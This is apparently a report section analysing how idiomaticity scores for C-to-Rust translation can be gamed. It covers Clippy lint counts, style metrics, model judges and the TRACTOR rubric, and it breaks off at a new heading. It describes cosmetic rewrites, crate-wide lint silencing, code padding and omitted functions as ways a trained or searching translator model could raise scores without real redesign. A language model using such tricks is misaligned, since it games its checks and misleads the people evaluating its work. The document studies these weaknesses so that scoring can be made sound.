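# Gaming idiomaticity rewards in C-to-Rust translation: lint counts, style metrics and model judges

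## Background: idiomatic Rust, linters and rewards

C-to-Rust translation converts existing C programs into Rust, a newer systems language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Some translators are transpilers, rule-based programs that convert source code mechanically. Others use a large language model to write the Rust. Both kinds can produce code that works but still reads like C, so translations are also scored for how idiomatic they are. Idiomatic Rust uses the language's own conventions and abstractions as an experienced Rust programmer would. Researchers score it by counting warnings from a style checker, computing complexity figures, or asking a language model for a rating. All of these scores can improve while the code keeps its C design. Gaming means raising a score, intentionally or not, without delivering the quality it stands for.

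### Why translate C to Rust

C leaves memory management to the programmer, and the compiler will usually accept a program that writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory it has already released. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, attribute about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's codebase to memory bugs. They add that rewriting cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, in Rust could have exposed more than half of its vulnerabilities.

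Rewriting old C code in Rust by hand costs too much for most of its owners. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust), a US defence research effort to automate the work. It aims for "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce". Six teams began work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests what they build.

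That goal requires more than working code. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's benchmark report, measures functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity, in roughly that order of importance. Idiomaticity is the hardest of the four to measure.

### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

Rust's safety depends on ownership. The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the official Rust book, gives three rules: each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope the program drops the value and frees its memory. The Rust compiler therefore determines where to free each allocation, while a C programmer has to free each one exactly once by hand. If a program assigns a heap-allocated string from `s1` to `s2`, ownership moves to `s2`, and any later use of `s1`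 is a compile error.

Moving ownership at every function call would be clumsy, so code can also borrow a value through a reference. A reference gives access to the value without the right to deallocate it. According to the Rust Project's *Aliasing* page, a value can have any number of read-only borrows at once or a single borrow that permits changes, but not both.

Some legitimate programs cannot satisfy these checks, for example those that talk directly to hardware or call C libraries. For them Rust has the `unsafe` keyword. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* lists five operations that the keyword permits:

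- following a raw pointer (the equivalent of a C pointer, which may be null or point to memory that is no longer valid)
- calling a function marked unsafe
- reading or changing a mutable global variable
- implementing an unsafe trait
- reading the fields of a union

The compiler goes on checking everything else inside an unsafe block. For those five operations the programmer answers for memory safety.

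### Working translations that are still C

Okhravi and colleagues introduce idiomaticity with three versions of a "hello world" program. The C original and the version they would expect from a skilled Rust developer are about equally short:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main() {
    printf("Hello World\n");
}
```

```rust
fn main() {
    println!("Hello World");
}
```

The remaining version comes from C2Rust, the main transpiler from C to Rust, and takes 11 lines where the skilled version takes 3. It opens with a header that switches off several compiler warnings. Then it declares C's `printf` as an external function and defines an unsafe function, `main_0`, which passes `printf` a zero-terminated byte string, cast twice to a C character pointer. `main_0` returns the integer 0, as a C program would, and the real `main` calls it inside an unsafe block and passes the result to the operating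 system as an exit code. The program is valid Rust and prints the same words, but Okhravi and colleagues would mark it down for readability, syntax and types.

In a toy example from Hong and Ryu, a C function divides a fraction's numerator by its denominator. It writes the answer through a pointer supplied by the caller (an output parameter) and returns 0 for success or -1 if the denominator is zero. C2Rust's translation keeps this design, including the raw pointers. In Hong and Ryu's improved version, the function borrows the fraction and returns an `Option<i32>`, which is either `None` or `Some` with a number inside. A caller of the C function who ignores the return code may print whatever the output variable held before the call. With `Option`, the caller must handle the possibility that there is no number before using it.

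There is also a halfway version, and it is easy to write:

```rust
fn frac_to_int(f: &Frac, res: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    if f.den == 0 { return -1; }
    *res = f.num / f.den;
    0
}
```

This translation has no raw pointers or unsafe code left, but it keeps the return code and the output parameter. Both are surviving C structure, meaning design carried over from the C source. The term also covers manual indexing, global mutable state and hand-managed buffers. A translator can remove all the unsafe code without changing the C design, or change the design and leave the unsafe code.

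The design change is hard to automate because facts that are implicit in C must be explicit in Rust. A C pointer parameter doesn't show whether the function reads from it, writes to it or frees it, so the translator has to infer this from how the whole program behaves. Hong and Ryu propose a series of program analyses to do this, one for each kind of C pattern. Using a language model is a simpler approach. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), a case study of one such translation system, says that language models can potentially take the target language's idioms into account, which rule-based systems typically do not. Wallach shows Google's Gemini turning a small password checker into clean, safe Rust on request. Hong and Ryu caution that models often produce code that has type errors or behaves differently from the original.

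### Why tests cannot supply the signal

The compiler catches type errors automatically, and automated tests easily catch many changes in behaviour. In the TRACTOR benchmark, a translation is correct if it reproduces the C program's observable behaviour on every test input. This means the same printed output, error output and return code, or for a library, the expected state after a call. Okhravi and colleagues state that this is an empirical standard, only as good as the coverage of the tests.

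Better coverage would not help with idiomaticity, though, which is a property of the source text, and tests never examine the source text. The skilled "hello world" and the C2Rust one get the same test results because they behave identically, however differently they read.

Tests can even favour the more C-like version. Wallach compares translations of a program that greets the user by a name given on the command line. He labels the C2Rust translation "bug-for-bug compatible": like the original, it crashes if the name is missing. The hand-written Rust substitutes an empty string. A test that ran both programs without a name and demanded the original behaviour would fail the better one. (The TRACTOR benchmark currently excludes from automated scoring any test input known to trigger undefined behaviour, the cases in which the C standard permits any result at all.)

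### Linters and Clippy

A signal about style therefore has to come from the code itself. The usual tool is a linter, which examines source code without running it and reports places that match known patterns. Rust's standard linter is Clippy. Each of its pattern checks is called a lint, and the Rust Project's *Clippy* documentation lists over 800, sorted into groups that each have a default setting.

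| Group | What its lints report | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| correctness | code that is wrong or useless | error |
| suspicious | code that is probably wrong, though the programmer may have meant it | warning |
| style | code with a more idiomatic equivalent | warning |
| complexity | simple operations in a roundabout form | warning |
| perf | code that could run faster in another form | warning |
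| pedantic | strict matters, with occasional false positives | off |
| restriction | use of particular language or library features | off |
| nursery | patterns whose lints are still under development | off |
| cargo | problems in the package's manifest file | off |

`clippy::all` contains only the five lint groups that are on by default. Of these, style is the one mostly about idiom. The Rust Project's guide to the groups, *Clippy's Lints*, calls style subjective and says programmers who disagree with a style lint are free to silence it with an annotation called an allow attribute, either for one item or for a whole crate (Rust's unit of compilation).

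A lint checks for only one pattern. The style lint `needless_return`, for example, reports an explicit `return` at the end of a block. Hong and Ryu's C2Rust version of the fraction function and their improved version both end with an explicit `return`, so they score the same on this lint. Deleting the word `return` (and the semicolon after the value) from the C2Rust version would clear the warning but leave the raw pointers, the return code and the output parameter unchanged. This is a cosmetic rewrite, meaning a change that improves a score without removing surviving C structure. It needs none of the program analysis that a real redesign requires, which is a large part of why these scores can be gamed.

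### From score to reward

Idiomaticity scores come in three kinds. A lint count is the number of Clippy findings in a translation, sometimes adjusted for program size. *ENCRUST* (2026), a translation system built on C2Rust's output, measures idiomatic quality by the number of warnings on the finished crate. A computed style metric is calculated from the code's size and branching, such as the maintainability index and the complexity measures in *Beyond Source Code* (2026). A model rating comes from a model judge, which is a language model asked to grade or compare code. According to *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026), the appeal of this approach is that a model can reason about non-idiomatic patterns in a broader context than Clippy's hard-coded rules allow.

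Such a score, used once to describe a finished translation, can at most mislead a reader. It becomes a reward when somebody trains, selects or repeatedly revises a translator to raise it. This happens in four ways.

**Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes translations, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The model then repeats whatever raised the score, including on programs it has never translated before.

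In **search over candidates**, the system generates many translations of the same C code and keeps the one with the best score. The model does not change, but selection can still favour a trick that the model rarely produces. Suppose 5% of candidates silence all their warnings with an `allow` attribute, and every other candidate has at least one warning left. Picking the candidate with the lowest lint count from 20 then selects a silenced one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and picking from 100 does so more than 99% of the time.

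In a **revision loop**, an agent (a language model that can use tools) submits a translation, receives a list of problems, and tries again. *SACTOR* (2025) works this way and accepts a translation only if the code works. It allows up to six attempts, with each retry informed by the earlier failures. If the requirement is instead that Clippy gives no warnings, the loop stops once the warnings are gone, whether the agent redesigned the code or made only superficial changes.

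**Benchmark ranking.** Developers keep the prompts and program versions that raise their ranking and drop the rest. This pressure is slower than the others, but it needs no automation and leaves little trace. Okhravi and colleagues withheld some of their test programs from the TRACTOR teams, which protects the correctness score against tuning. But the scripts for the automated style measures are public, so a team can run them on its own output as often as it likes.

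### Evaluations and training runs

Nearly all the published evidence that these scores can be misleading comes from evaluations, in which researchers scored finished translations and then looked at the code. Okhravi and colleagues report project-wide allow attributes that hid relevant Clippy findings, and write that overusing such attributes can "game" the count. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) found almost no perf warnings in transpiler output, although the code was far from idiomatic. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* offers a possible explanation, which is that lints detect slips in ordinary Rust, and code full of raw pointers may never contain the constructs that trigger them. Because a transpiler follows fixed rules, its warning count can be misleadingly low even if nobody optimised for it.

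Evidence from training is much thinner. Reinforcement learning has been used for C-to-Rust translation. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) describes a reward based on compilation and unit tests, and *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that combines execution results with a learned model's score for the reasoning and the translation. There is no known published case of researchers training a C-to-Rust translator on a lint count, a style metric or an idiomaticity rating and then reporting gaming. One may well exist, since the field is young and laboratories do not publish everything they train. The loopholes themselves have been observed, but it is still an inference that a translator trained on these scores would learn to use them.

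## Defining an idiomatic translation before scoring it

To recognise gaming, a researcher needs a description of idiomatic Rust that doesn't depend on the score, but some projects don't have one. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which evaluates a translator called PtrTrans, counts Clippy's warnings and errors and takes a lower total to mean a more idiomatic translation. If that is the whole definition, a translator can make its output count as perfectly idiomatic by silencing every warning.

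### Shorter definitions and their gaps

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* groups quality problems into 18 categories, based on a manual review of 803 Clippy lints. One category is non-idiomatic code, defined as code that does not follow Rust's conventions, patterns or best practices. This definition is accurate, but a rater could not tell from it what to look for. Using human-written code as the standard would not solve this either, because the study's baseline of hand-written Rust versions of the same programs also had readability and idiomaticity problems.

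Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, gives a definition concrete enough for a machine to enforce. It has five criteria:

- No function signature contains `unsafe`.
- Buffers arrive as slices instead of raw pointers. (A slice is a reference to a run of elements that also carries their number.)
- Global state does not use `static mut`, Rust's unprotected mutable global variable.
- Only functions on the boundary with C code use C's calling convention.
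- Rust equivalents replace C library routines such as `strlen` and `malloc`.

Sartakov used the criteria to translate iodine, a network tunnel of about 12,500 lines of C. The system treated any violation as a hard error, like a failure to compile, so the language model had to revise its code.

Sartakov says the list is not exhaustive, and the paper's worked example supports this. The function `readname` decodes a domain name from a network packet. Its idiomatic version has no raw pointers, but the caller still passes in a position for the function to update and a buffer for it to fill, and gets an integer back. A caller-supplied buffer can be good Rust (the standard library reads files that way). But `readname` also takes a separate length, which looks left over from the C, since a slice already stores its length.

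The criterion on global state is more debatable. Sartakov's system converted 37 `static mut` globals into atomics or mutexes, which threads can share safely. This removes a source of undefined behaviour, but the state is still global and mutable. The TRACTOR benchmark's rubric classes using a shared mutex as soon as sharing arises as an anti-idiom, and gives its top rating to code whose architecture minimises shared state. Anyone designing a score has to choose between these positions.

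### The TRACTOR rubric

The rubric is the manual half of the benchmark's idiomaticity evaluation, alongside an automated lint count. Okhravi and colleagues have raters read each translation and score it from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Level 1 is code that a reviewer would reject. Level 3 applies the common Rust idioms correctly, with occasional lapses that a review would catch, and level 5 could serve as a teaching example. Raters use levels 2 and 4 for code that falls between these anchors. Level 2 is also described as code that attempts common idioms but misapplies them structurally, which matters for gaming.

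The six dimensions are:

1. **Project structure.** Raters ask whether the translation looks like a normal Rust project. A level 1 project may lack a `Cargo.toml` (the package's manifest file) and make every item public. Level 3 has the standard layout and passes the formatter and Clippy, and a level 5 layout could be a template for other projects.
2. **Ownership and data flow.** Level 1 code copies values with `.clone()` all over the place to get past the compiler's ownership checks. Level 3 code mostly borrows. At level 5 the translator has restructured ownership to fit the problem.
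3. **Error handling and unsafe code.** At level 1, ordinary errors crash the program, or functions report them through magic values such as -1. Level 3 code passes typed errors up to the caller and has a comment beginning `SAFETY:` before each unsafe block. At level 5 the public interface alone makes clear how the code can fail.
4. **Types and abstractions.** Level 1 code uses integer flags where an enum belongs (an enum is a type with a fixed list of named variants). With level 5 types, the interface is almost impossible to misuse.
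5. **Expression and control flow.** The heading for level 1 is "C control flow in Rust", and its typical sign is a loop that counts through index numbers. Level 3 code uses iterator methods, such as `map` and `filter`, where they simplify things. Level 5 does not mean more of them: a plain `for` loop is fine if it reads better, as long as the choice is deliberate.
6. **API, naming and documentation.** At level 1, nobody could use the code without reading its source. Level 3 code documents its public items, with an "# Errors" heading where a function can fail. At level 5 the public interface teaches its own use.

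The feature list for the benchmark's first set of test programs includes output parameters, but none of the descriptors mentions them. Raters have to catch them under ownership or types.

Any finding from Clippy's correctness or suspicious groups caps the manual rating for error handling at 2 until someone resolves it. Findings from the analyser rapx that border on undefined behaviour have the same effect, and undefined behaviour itself lowers the cap to 1. A clean run does not raise the rating, so a translator has less to gain from the cap than from a lint count, where every cleared warning improves the score.

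However, the rule can limit the error-handling score for unrelated reasons. The correctness lint `approx_constant`, for example, reports numbers such as 3.14 for which Rust already provides named constants, so a translation that writes π in digits would get at most 2 for error handling. Okhravi and colleagues accept an allow attribute on such a line when the digits have to match the C program's arithmetic. But they don't define "resolved", so raters need to check whether someone fixed a finding that no longer appears or only silenced it.

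### Agreeing on the target first

Okhravi and colleagues recommend that raters start with the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. Each rater then scores the translation independently, backing every score with specific observations from the source. Afterwards, they settle large disagreements by discussion. The order matters because fluent-looking code is persuasive, and raters who have already agreed that a function should return an `Option` will notice if it doesn't.

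Translators also need a definition of idiomatic Rust. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation tool for the TRACTOR programme and says that the tool's developers constantly ask "What would a Rust developer write?" The question is most urgent for data structures, because the tool translates them before the functions that use them, and a poor choice can rule out an idiomatic version of a function much later.

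*Translating C To Rust* (2024), a user study of translation by hand, found that participants moved away from the low-level structure of the C code by mapping its data types to similar Rust ones. Their first choice of type was often not the best, and in ten cases they refined or changed it before the final version. Raters' first ideas may also be wrong, so they should probably sketch at least the function signatures and main types before they agree on a target.

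The procedure should make ratings more consistent, but the benchmark report has no figures on how closely raters agree.

### Text-checkable and design-level descriptors

Okhravi and colleagues list their descriptors by dimension and level. To guard against gaming, it is more useful to sort them by what it takes to check them. A text search or a standard tool can confirm some, while others require a person or a very good model judge to understand the design.

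| Dimension | A search or tool can confirm | Someone has to read the design |
|---|---|---|
| Project structure | `Cargo.toml` and README present; no leftover `todo!()` | modules mirror the problem domain |
| Ownership and data flow | slices in parameter types; few calls to `.clone()` | ownership fits the problem |
| Error handling and unsafe code | a `SAFETY:` comment before each unsafe block; no `.unwrap()` outside tests | the comment is true; the ways to fail are clear from the interface |
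| Types and abstractions | standard conversions; `Debug` on public types | types carry invariants (conditions that must always hold), so misuse does not compile |
| Expression and control flow | iterator methods; no loops over `0..v.len()` | each choice between a loop and a chain is deliberate |
| API, naming and documentation | doc comments; "# Errors" headings; examples that run | the documentation gives the right mental model |

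A translator can satisfy the middle column without understanding the program. The comment "SAFETY: this pointer is always valid" takes no analysis to write, and a search finds it whether or not it is true. A search for `todo!()` finds only the unfinished functions that use it. When Arvinte and Cornelius translated a command-line program built on the library libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, the compiler was the only feedback. The result compiled, but several file-system functions were stubs.

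The right-hand column can depend on code far from the line in question. Arvinte and Cornelius give the example of a C data structure with a field called `hash_table`, whose type is `void *`, a pointer to anything. What it points to is clear only from a function elsewhere in the program that converts the pointer before using it. When the prompt included that function, the model GPT-5.6 Sol gave the field the proper Rust type in all ten attempts. A rater checking the Rust type has to find the same function.

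Nearly all the level 5 descriptors belong in the right-hand column, while many level 3 descriptors belong in the middle one. A translator rewarded only for what a search can confirm could therefore approach level 3 on several dimensions while keeping the C program's design. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, and no one has measured it.

Signs that can be checked in the text are still useful evidence, because a real redesign often changes them too. In Sartakov's translation of iodine, a single enum replaced eight wrapper functions and four duplicated structures full of function pointers. Sartakov tracked progress by counting leftovers of C in the text, and this change sharply reduced the count.

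### What a library has to keep

How far a translator may redesign the code depends on whether other programs call it. An executable only has to behave like the original, so in the TRACTOR benchmark its translation can change function signatures and project structure freely. A library must keep the symbols and signatures of the C version. Okhravi and colleagues want a drop-in replacement, which lets the owner of a large C codebase move it to Rust piece by piece. Such a replacement needs some unsafe code and some C-style signatures, however good the translation is. Arvinte and Cornelius count 68 libraries among the 80 projects in the benchmark's second set, so these constraints apply to most of them.

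Arvinte and Cornelius's tool deals with this by keeping the boundary with C separate. The model first writes a Rust version in a module where the compiler forbids unsafe code. Then bindgen, a program that generates Rust declarations from C ones, supplies the signature for a C-compatible wrapper, and the model fills in only the body. The tool rejects the answer if its signature differs from bindgen's by even one byte. Arvinte and Cornelius accept unsafe code in these wrappers only until the callers are also in Rust and the wrappers can be removed.

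Raters should therefore not mark down a library for its wrappers' signatures, but they do have to read the wrappers' bodies. Okhravi and colleagues saw at least one translation in which the unsafe wrapper never called the safe function and instead contained a complete second implementation.

### Three translations of one function

A small C function is enough to show how the definitions work in practice. `max_of` finds the largest of `n` integers:

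```c
int max_of(const int *v, int n, int *out) {
    if (n <= 0) return -1;
    int max = v[0];
    int i = 1;
    while (i < n) {
        if (v[i] > max) max = v[i];
        i++;
    }
    *out = max;
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose first that it belongs to an executable, so that the translator can change anything. Version A is safe Rust and follows the C line by line:

```rust
pub fn max_of(v: &[i32], n: i32, out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
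    if n <= 0 {
        return -1;
    }
    let mut max = v[0];
    let mut i = 1;
    while i < n {
        if v[i as usize] > max {
            max = v[i as usize];
        }
        i += 1;
    }
    *out = max;
    return 0;
}
```

C programmers write functions like this because C has no tuples or `Option` type, as Hong and Ryu explain in their 2024 paper *Don’t Write, but Return*. Rust has both, so version A keeps a workaround that Rust doesn't need.

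Version B is a cosmetic rewrite of version A:

```rust
#![allow(clippy::all)]

/// Elegant, idiomatic maximum search using Rust's powerful iterators.
pub fn max_of(values: &[i32], count: i32, maximum: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    if count <= 0 {
        return -1;
    }
    let mut largest = values[0];
    // Expressive functional traversal with zero-cost abstractions.
    (1..count as usize).for_each(|index| {
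        if values[index] > largest {
            largest = values[index];
        }
    });
    *maximum = largest;
    0
}
```

The names are longer, the comments are full of praise, and `for_each` has replaced the `while` loop. The attribute on the first line turns off Clippy's default lints for the whole crate. The function still iterates by index, writes its result through an output parameter and returns -1 on failure.

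Version C changes the design:

```rust
/// Returns the largest value, or `None` if the slice is empty.
pub fn max_of(values: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    values.iter().copied().max()
}
```

Version C no longer takes a separate count, so a caller cannot pass one larger than the slice. In versions A and B, that mistake crashes the program.

If `max_of` belongs to a library instead, version C can move into an inner module behind a wrapper with the original C signature:

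```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn max_of(v: *const i32, n: i32, out: *mut i32) -> i32 {
    if n <= 0 {
        return -1;
    }
    // SAFETY: the caller guarantees that v points to n integers.
    let values = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(v, n as usize) };
    match inner::max_of(values) {
        Some(max) => {
            // SAFETY: the caller guarantees that out is writable.
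            unsafe { *out = max };
            0
        }
        None => -1,
    }
}
```

The return code and the output parameter reappear only where C callers need them. Rust code in the library can call the inner function directly.

The following ratings apply the TRACTOR rubric to the three versions, without the wrapper. They are the author's own, and other raters might differ by a level on some of them. They leave out project structure because a single function doesn't have any.

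| Dimension | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and data flow | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Error handling and unsafe code | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Types and abstractions | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Expression and control flow | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| API, naming and documentation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Versions A and B borrow a slice, which would earn a 3 for ownership, but the output parameter lowers that to 2. Both get 1 for error handling because of the -1, and 1 for types because they report status as a bare integer. Version C gets only 3 for documentation because its comment is accurate but has no runnable example.

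Version B scores two points more than version A because of the rubric's wording. Version B attempts an iterator idiom but misapplies it structurally, which matches the rubric's description of level 2. It also has a doc comment, which version A lacks, although the comment doesn't explain what -1 means. So even a careful manual rating can slightly reward a cosmetic rewrite. Version B still scores far below version C because the remaining dimensions depend on the signature, which is the same in versions A and B apart from the names.

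Purely textual checks would not preserve that gap. Versions A and B both meet all five of Sartakov's criteria. A search for slice parameters, doc comments and iterator methods would find all three in both versions B and C.

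## Counting Clippy warnings

Clippy's warning count is a textual check too, with several hundred patterns instead of Sartakov's five. It sounds like a single measurement. In practice, whoever takes it has to decide which lint groups to include, which lines of Clippy's output to count, and what to divide the total by. Four published evaluations made these choices in four different ways:

| Evaluation | Lints counted | Total divided by |
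|---|---|---|
| *ENCRUST* | whatever a plain run prints as a warning | nothing |
| *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* | cargo, complexity, correctness, perf, suspicious | thousands of lines, with a correction for growth in size |
| *Beyond Source Code* | correctness, suspicious, style, complexity, perf | lines of C |
| *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* | not stated; results sorted into 18 categories | thousands of lines of Rust |

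Each choice affects how good a translation looks, and each leaves different ways to lower the number without improving the code.

### Which lints to include

*Beyond Source Code* tests whether a language model writes better Rust from a description of a program than from the program itself. GPT-5.2 translated 300 short C programs from a collection of programming exercises. It received the C code, a plain-English specification that a model had written from the code, or both. The researchers counted Clippy warnings only from the five lint groups that are on by default.

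*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, which presents a translator called Rustine, also excludes nursery and restriction. But its idiomaticity score includes the cargo group and omits style, which it reports separately as a sign of readability. Omitting style is odd because it is the group that is mostly about idiom. Including cargo is also odd, because one of its lints flags packages that lack details such as a description or a licence, so a translator could improve its idiomaticity score by filling in the manifest.

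In *Beyond Source Code*, style lints produced 83% to 86% of the warnings in each setting. Translations made from C code alone have 1,302 warnings with style lints and 218 without them, while those made from specifications alone have 552 and 96. The order of the three settings is the same either way, but translations made from code and specifications together have 76% more warnings than those made from specifications alone when style lints are included, and 38% more when they are excluded.

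Excluding the restriction group also leaves out the lints for `.unwrap()`, which crashes the program if a value is missing, `panic!`, which crashes it outright, and `todo!`, which marks unfinished code. The TRACTOR rubric rules out `.unwrap()` outside tests at level 3, but a default Clippy run doesn't warn about it. A scorer can avoid this gap by turning on a few restriction lints individually.

A raw total gives every finding the same weight, whichever lint groups are included. A correctness error, which is enough to cap a manual rating in the TRACTOR benchmark, counts the same as a redundant `return`.

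### Which lines of output to count

*ENCRUST* gives its exact command, so its count is the easiest to examine:

```
cargo clippy 2>&1 | grep -c "^warning"
```

The first half runs Clippy through cargo, Rust's build tool, and merges its error output with its normal output. The second half counts the lines that begin with "warning".

The command only approximates the number of Clippy warnings. Correctness lints are errors by default, so their messages begin with "error" and the command skips them. *ENCRUST* takes a count of zero to mean that Clippy found no problems, but a crate with only correctness findings would also score zero. The PtrTrans evaluation avoids this by adding up warnings and errors. The command can also overcount, because cargo normally ends its output for each build target with a line that begins with "warning" and gives the number of warnings. It also counts the compiler's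 own warnings, such as those about unused variables, because they have the same format.

An extra line or two matters for the sorting program qsort, whose C2Rust translation has seven warnings, but not for optipng, an image compressor whose translation has 4,964.

The missing errors are more serious, and a small change to version A of `max_of` would cause one. If a translator changes the type of `n` from `i32` to `usize`, Rust's usual type for sizes, `n` can no longer be negative. The inherited test `n <= 0` then succeeds only when `n` is 0, and Clippy reports the comparison as a correctness error. Rustine's score would include this error, but ENCRUST's command would miss it.

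Clippy can also print its findings as structured data (JSON) that includes the name of each finding's lint. Counting by name avoids all of these problems and shows which lints make up the total, but the count can still include duplicates. *Beyond Source Code* gives 11 non-zero counts by lint group and setting, and all are even, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. Possibly Clippy checked each file twice, once for the program and once for its tests, and the researchers counted both reports. Doubling every count would not affect the comparison between settings, but it would distort comparisons with other papers' figures.

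Totals also need checking against the individual counts. *ENCRUST* gives 2,951 warnings as the C2Rust total for seven programs from GNU coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, but the seven individual counts add up to 3,447. ENCRUST's own translations have 1,495 warnings, which is 49% or 57% fewer than C2Rust's, depending on which total is used.

### Lines of C or lines of Rust

Longer programs have more places for a warning, so most evaluations divide the warning count by the program's size. That size can be measured on the C source or the Rust translation, but the translator controls the size of the Rust version.

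A translator could turn 1,000 lines of C into either 1,000 lines of Rust with 40 warnings or 1,800 padded lines with 54 warnings. The 1,800 figure is realistic because *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* cites a finding that transpilers can make code 1.8 times as long.

| | Compact version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 40 | 54 |
| Warnings per 1,000 lines of Rust | 40 | 30 |
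| Warnings per 1,000 lines of C | 40 | 54 |

Dividing by lines of Rust makes the padded version look better, even though it has more warnings and does the same job.

Rustine's formula is meant to prevent this. It multiplies the number of warnings per thousand lines by the translation's size inflation, which is its length in Rust divided by the length of the original in C. The paper does not specify whether the thousand lines are Rust or C. If they are Rust, the formula is simpler than it looks. With *F* warnings, *R* lines of Rust and *C* lines of C:

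(*R* / *C*) × (1,000 × *F* / *R*) = 1,000 × *F* / *C*

If the thousand lines are Rust, the Rust lines cancel out and the result is the number of warnings per thousand lines of C. If they are C, the result is 1,000 × *F* × *R* / *C*², which counts inflation twice, and the padded version would score 97 instead of 54. The first reading is more likely, since *Beyond Source Code* divides by lines of C and cites the Rustine paper as precedent.

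The choice can affect real results. *Beyond Source Code* gives the number of lines in both languages, so it is possible to work out both rates:

| Model received | Warnings | Per 1,000 lines of C | Per 1,000 lines of Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| specification only | 552 | 29.8 | 22.8 |
| code and specification | 974 | 52.6 | 41.6 |
| code only | 1,302 | 70.3 | 46.8 |

The ranking is the same whether warnings are divided by the length of the C source or the length of the Rust translation. But translations from code alone look 34% worse than those from code and specification when the divisor is C length, and only 12% worse when it is Rust length, because the translations from code alone are longer.

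The warning rate also depends on how lines are counted. Rustine's line counter ignores comments and blank lines. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* includes comments and attributes, so under that definition a translator could lower its warning rate just by adding comments.

Lines of C are a safer divisor because the translator cannot change them. All translations of a program then have the same divisor, so they rank the same as they would by raw count. ENCRUST therefore loses little by using raw counts to compare tools on one program, but its totals over several programs are less informative. Optipng alone accounts for 69% of C2Rust's warnings in the eight C libraries that ENCRUST also translated, so the total mostly reflects optipng. Averaging the per-program rates would give each program equal weight.

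Dividing by lines of C still lets a translator cheat by omitting code, since a missing function has no warnings. *ENCRUST* faced a similar problem when comparing its unsafe code with that of EvoC2Rust, a translator that leaves out any function it fails to translate, and filled the gaps with C2Rust's versions before counting. For lint counts, a simple precaution is to score only translations that compile and pass their tests, though functions that the tests never call could still be empty.

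Researchers also have to know whether their line counts are for C or Rust. *ENCRUST* lists its seven coreutils programs as 65,117 lines of C in total. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* lists the same count for each program, but as lines of Rust in C2Rust's translation, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

### Warnings that appear as the code improves

Even a careful count has a problem that no divisor can fix. Many lints only find anything once the code is nearly idiomatic.

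This is why transpiler output had almost no perf warnings. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* compared Rustine with six earlier translators on 23 programs. For the largest program, C2Rust's translation has 35,228 lines of unsafe code and Rustine's has 34. Yet Rustine's safe code triggers perf warnings that C2Rust's doesn't. In one case, Clippy flagged a safe loop that copied a buffer and suggested a better way to write it, but didn't flag C2Rust's version, which used raw pointers. The paper concludes that nobody should judge idiomaticity by Clippy warnings alone.

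Correctness lints can behave in the same way. The researchers judged most of Rustine's correctness warnings to be false positives or acceptable compromises. Some came from automatically generated declarations for C libraries, and others from numerical constants that the C program had defined itself and that Rust already provides. Others arose as in the `usize` example, where Rustine had improved the type of a length but kept the C program's bounds check. That warning is useful because it identifies a check left over from the C program, but a translation that kept the C integer type would have the same check and no warning.

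*Beyond Source Code* found a similar pattern on a very small scale. Translations from specifications alone had the fewest warnings in nearly every group, but they had six correctness warnings, compared with two for translations from code alone. All six came from checks that the Rust types made redundant.

ENCRUST's results show how far this can distort a comparison. The system uses GPT-4o to replace the unsafe functions in C2Rust's output with safe ones. In four of the eight libraries the amount of unsafe code fell and the number of warnings rose:

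| Library | Unsafe lines, C2Rust | Unsafe lines, ENCRUST | Warnings, C2Rust | Warnings, ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genann | 557 | 333 | 32 | 59 |
| lil | 5,416 | 3,012 | 583 | 698 |
| qsort | 67 | 45 | 7 | 16 |
| urlparser | 1,627 | 1,591 | 153 | 196 |

In the other four libraries, both numbers fell. *ENCRUST* doesn't break the warnings down by lint, so readers can't tell how many of the new ones concern code that is closer to idiomatic Rust and how many concern ordinary flaws in GPT-4o's work. Less unsafe code also isn't necessarily more idiomatic. Still, qsort went from 11 raw pointer dereferences to none while its warning count more than doubled, and its style is unlikely to have become twice as bad.

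The same thing happened between ENCRUST's two phases. The first translates one function at a time. In the second, an agent works on the whole program and tries to remove what the first left behind, including mutable globals and wrapper functions. On the coreutils programs, the second phase improved all five of ENCRUST's safety measures, and unsafe code fell from 27,424 lines to 25,724, but the warning count rose from 1,463 to 1,495. A system that kept the version with fewer warnings would have discarded the second phase's work.

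This matters more for a reward than for an evaluation. A translator trained on warning counts gets a worse score for a partial redesign that exposes new warnings, and may never reach the complete redesign that would clear them. It could score better by keeping raw pointers, which many lints don't check. This is also an inference from how the lints work.

### Seven programs checked by Clippy and GPT-4o

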